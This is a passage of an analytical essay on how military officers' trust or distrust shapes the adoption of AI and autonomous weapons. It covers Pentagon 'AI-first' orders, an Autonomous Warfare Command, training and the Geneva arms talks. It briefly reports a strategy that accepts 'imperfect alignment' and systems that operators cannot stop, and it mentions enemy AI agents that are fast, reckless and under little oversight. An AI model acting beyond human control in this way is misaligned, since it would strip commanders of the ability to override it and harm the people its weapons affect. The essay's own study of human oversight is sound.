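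Enthusiasm among decision-makers can speed adoption. Sources told The Washington Post that Israel's military intelligence corps had removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. If so, those leaders can no longer use their posts to slow adoption.

Among operators, F-16 pilots are the clearest case of attitudes affecting adoption. Their distrust of the jet's automatic collision-avoidance system did not stop it but may have delayed it, though the technology also took decades to mature. Their distrust more clearly improved the design, because engineers made the system wait until pilots would have pulled up by themselves.

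Ukrainian drone crews have pushed for software that can finish an attack without a video link, because jamming can cut that link. The software costs about $25 per drone, so a unit may not have to persuade a procurement office to buy it.

Commanders who advise politicians have mostly argued for more AI, at least in public. Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, backed his warning about falling behind with a task force that can bypass the usual procurement rules. Commanders express doubt in public much less often, but Breaking Defense (2019) noted that the four-star chief of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command still didn't trust the AI in Project Maven. The general's doubts may have led to improvements, but they did not stop the programme, and American forces used its successor against Iran.

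### Orders to hurry

American officers now work under strong pressure to adopt AI. The Pentagon issued three coordinated memoranda on 9 January 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One of the memoranda sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. In it, Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

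An AI system is usually called aligned when it does what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word and could have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. The usual sense fits better, because a later strategy for AI on warships and with Marine units applies the same trade-off to the systems themselves, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Those systems have to keep working when jamming cuts communications and a distant operator can't stop them.

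Several of the January orders affect what doubtful officers can do:

- Measures of usage and "mission impact" will mainly decide which AI projects keep their funding.
- A Pentagon budget office will review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.
- The forces should be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

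A colonel who thinks a drone swarm isn't ready can still say so. But if she runs her exercise without AI or autonomous systems, she may lose part of its budget.

The board's power might even extend to the rule on human judgment in Directive 3000.09, because that rule is a policy and not a statute, but the memorandum doesn't mention the directive. The draft law that a Senate committee approved in June would put the rule outside the board's power.

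Hegseth also wants to remove barriers to "test and evaluation", and Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as calling these barriers "operational risks". It is unclear whether he objects to slow testing or to testing itself. Testing faster would help officers decide what to trust, but cutting tests would take away the evidence that Finnish staff officers and American infantry soldiers said they needed.

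#### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' scattered drone projects. A one-page memo of 30 November sets its deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

| Deadline | Step |
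|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces, and direct the services on career fields and ratings (the Navy's enlisted trades) for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers, including powers to buy equipment |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the two officials who signed the memo wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress passes no legislation. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

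The career fields may change attitudes the most. Unlike a fighter pilot, a robotics specialist will depend on uncrewed systems for promotion, and in ten years some of these specialists may be writing requirements. They will have a reason to want more of these systems, but they will also know the faults better than most people. Enlisted members may gain some influence too. Max Strasiser, one of the two signatories, is a senior chief petty officer in the Navy SEALs who previously led the development of uncrewed boats and aircraft.

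Vincent quotes the command's mission as building affordable "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers. These could include drones that a person flies, so the command does not have to prefer weapons that choose their own targets, despite its name. An officer could support the command and still want to approve every attack.

#### Making airmen comfortable

The Air Force is trying to change attitudes more directly. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), it will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make its leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The permissions presumably govern what an agent may do without asking, so they could limit even an agent that everyone trusts.

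Senior leaders have sent mixed messages about relying on AI. In May 2026, Vice President JD Vance warned Air Force Academy graduates not to "submit" to it (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). A new lieutenant could follow both Vance and Hegseth by using AI often and overruling it when necessary. But her commander will find it much easier to count how often she used AI than to assess how well she judged when not to use it.

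### Does distrust slow adoption?

Distrust can slow the use of a system. Lushenko warns that service members may be so sceptical of AI that they keep intervening in its decisions and lose the speed it was supposed to provide. He gives the example, in an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, of an army that still takes too long to approve targets. The Air Force's leaders apparently share this worry, since they are trying to make airmen comfortable with agents.

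But an army can buy a weapon that its soldiers don't trust. Senior American officers supported machine-directed warfare on the battlefield more than they trusted it, and officers like them could approve a system that their operators then avoid. On Lushenko and colleagues' podcast, Sparrow warned that plans may go awry after the purchase if the people who introduce a technology don't understand how its users feel about it.

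Lushenko said on the podcast that he had offered every chaplain in the US Army a survey about drone strikes, which varied how strict the targeting standards were and whether the strikes took place in a declared war zone. He found that chaplains could consider a strike legitimate without supporting it to the same degree. A questionnaire that measures only trust, or only legitimacy, is therefore a poor guide to whether respondents would support buying a weapon.

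The Pentagon's new funding rule might allow operators' distrust to limit purchases. If usage decides which projects survive, a tool that sergeants don't use should lose its funding, which would give them an influence over procurement that they have seldom had. This works only if they are free not to use it. A commander under orders to be "AI-first" can raise the usage figure by telling everyone to open the program each morning, and the figure then measures whether troops follow orders.

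Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the strategy for measuring success by speed of adoption instead of reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, because the strategy also measures mission impact. But impact is hard to establish in peacetime, and an office that has to report every month will be tempted to rely on speed of adoption, which is easier to measure.

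Operators' distrust might even lead to more autonomy. Suppose that an air-defence crew keeps overruling a system that is usually right, and simulated missiles get through in every exercise. The commander could retrain the crew or improve the display, but could also take away their power to overrule the system. None of the cases above ended this way, but the possibility is a reason not to count on sceptical operators as a safeguard.

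Judging by the record, operators' distrust seems more likely to delay and improve a system than to stop it. The collision-avoidance system reached the squadrons in a form pilots could accept, and Maven continued despite a four-star general's doubts. These cases are a biased sample, though, because a project that officers quietly ended early would probably leave little public trace.

### What a rival's weapons change

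Commanders remain responsible for what their weapons do, so they need a strong reason to accept one that may behave unpredictably. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that commanders will accept autonomous systems because armies will need them to survive and win. Machines don't tire, so they can keep attacking through lulls when an enemy would normally recover, and they can go where a commander would rather not send people.

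If officers think this way, fear of a better-armed enemy should override their doubts. The survey evidence seems contradictory at first. Senior American officers did not trust a technology more when an adversary had adopted it, while Finnish officers in autumn 2025 rejected limits on AI because they thought limits would help an adversary.

Both results can be true because the Americans rated their trust in a system, while the Finns judged a restriction. If Major Hale, the hypothetical artillery officer, hears that the enemy has a loitering munition like hers, that doesn't make hers any more likely to hit the right vehicle. But it does give her a reason to reconsider her view that the army shouldn't own it, because going without it would now put her guns at a disadvantage.

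Lushenko asked every officer to imagine a war against a powerful adversary, whichever country a profile named, while the Finnish officers brought up adversaries unprompted in their comments. Some wrote that limiting AI to routine tasks would deliberately weaken their own side, and Turunen and Keinonen report that officers also mentioned the need to fight other AI.

Neither survey shows that officers would field a weapon they considered unreliable just because an enemy had one. Finnish respondents who commented in favour of wider use still asked for humans to keep responsibility. To test this directly, researchers could present officers with a system that has a stated failure rate, tell only some of them about a rival's version, and ask each officer separate questions about whether they trust the system, would buy it and would use it.

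A rival's AI can also be a reason for caution. Experts in *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) say the American military has to work out how to fight enemy agents that are fast, reckless and under less oversight. An officer who takes that warning seriously might fund defences against such agents before building equally reckless ones.

### Training to trust and training to refuse

Supporters of military AI often see training as the way to overcome distrust. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said simulations and exercises will be key to raising operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft, semi-autonomous drones meant to fly with crewed fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). He is probably right that experience will help. Test pilots came to trust the collision-avoidance system partly because they had repeatedly seen it work.

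But trust can rise without becoming better matched to a system's reliability. Suppose a drone identifies vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time over open ground and 60 percent over forest. A pilot who can't tell the correct identifications from the wrong ones accepts 80 percent of them in both places. Training then raises her acceptance to 95 percent in both. Out of every hundred identifications over open ground, she now accepts about 90 correct ones instead of 76, but over forest she accepts 38 wrong ones instead of 32. Good training would have made her more trusting over open ground and less trusting over forest.

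People tend to stop checking automation that seldom fails, so exercises in which the simulated drone always performs well could teach pilots to be careless. To prevent this, instructors would have to plant errors and give pilots credit for catching them. A programme could make operators more trusting and more comfortable without doing so, and without teaching pilots when to refuse.

On the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Henschke suggested that armed forces could teach people to question an AI's commands much as they teach them to question a human's. He supposed that many soldiers a century ago thought training in the laws of war was too hard or would weaken the army, yet such training now exists. The comparison is encouraging, but a soldier can ask a human commander to explain an order, while a machine's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. Sparrow wanted more attention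 to institutional culture. A lieutenant who wrongly overrules a machine will probably overrule one again only if her superiors don't punish honest mistakes.

In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), an Air Force lieutenant colonel at the time of writing, considers when a commander should refuse. He suggests treating a large language model like a junior lieutenant and judging its character, competence and control. Competence includes staying accurate in new or hostile conditions. Control means that commanders can override, audit and understand what the model produces. Perry scored several models this way, and none was perfect. He also found that existing tests measure transparency and accountability poorly, which leaves a gap in the part of his method that matters most for deciding whether to refuse.

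His scores also show how quickly calibrated trust can go out of date. His paper was accepted in May 2025 and published in March 2026, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release. An officer who has spent six months learning where one model fails may suddenly have to use a different one, for which Perry's questions would still be useful but his scores would not.

To calibrate their trust in a system, officers also need to find out when it was wrong. An operator can, at least in principle, check whether a system identified a target correctly. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that the usual evidence of reliability helps least when a system produces plans or predictions. A staff officer who rejects an AI's plan never learns how it would have turned out. Calibrated trust is therefore much easier to teach for target-recognition systems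 than for the AI agents the Pentagon wants for campaign planning.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittle and opaque systems are a problem for designers to solve, not operators, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military fields a system. ARI wants systems certified before the government awards a contract. This is a good argument against relying on training alone, because even a well-trained soldier can't stop a weapon that has no stop control. But designers and operators are less separate than ARI suggests. For example, pilots' complaints shaped the design of the collision-avoidance system.

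### Human control and rules from Geneva

Diplomats have so far done little to help officers who value human control and international rules. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed.

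About a hundred countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The agreement does not settle whether any rules will be binding. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a text that would restrict its own weapons.

The Autonomous Warfare Command should be operating by October 2027, before the Geneva talks are due to finish. If both keep to schedule, the United States will have set up the headquarters and created careers there before it knows the rules. A ban on some of the command's weapons would then threaten jobs as well as equipment. But American officers would also have more experience of which controls work in practice, which they could share with the diplomats.

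There is little sign that officers' views shaped the American position. The officers in Lushenko's study trusted AI more when it was under international regulation, but he didn't ask them whether their country should sign a treaty. Serving officers have little freedom to contradict their government in public, though retired officers have more. The News International reports that some former military officials want states to consider a process outside the current UN framework. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines was negotiated this way, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might be stronger than anything the UN talks in Geneva can produce, but it would probably not bind the countries whose weapons matter most.

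Rules could also make armed forces more willing to use autonomous weapons. If regulation raises trust among officers, as Lushenko's experiment suggests, officers may rely more on the weapons the rules permit. For example, requiring an emergency stop would exclude some weapons but might persuade infantry soldiers to accept others. American regulation raised officers' trust about as much as international regulation did, so Congress could have much the same effect without waiting for an international agreement.
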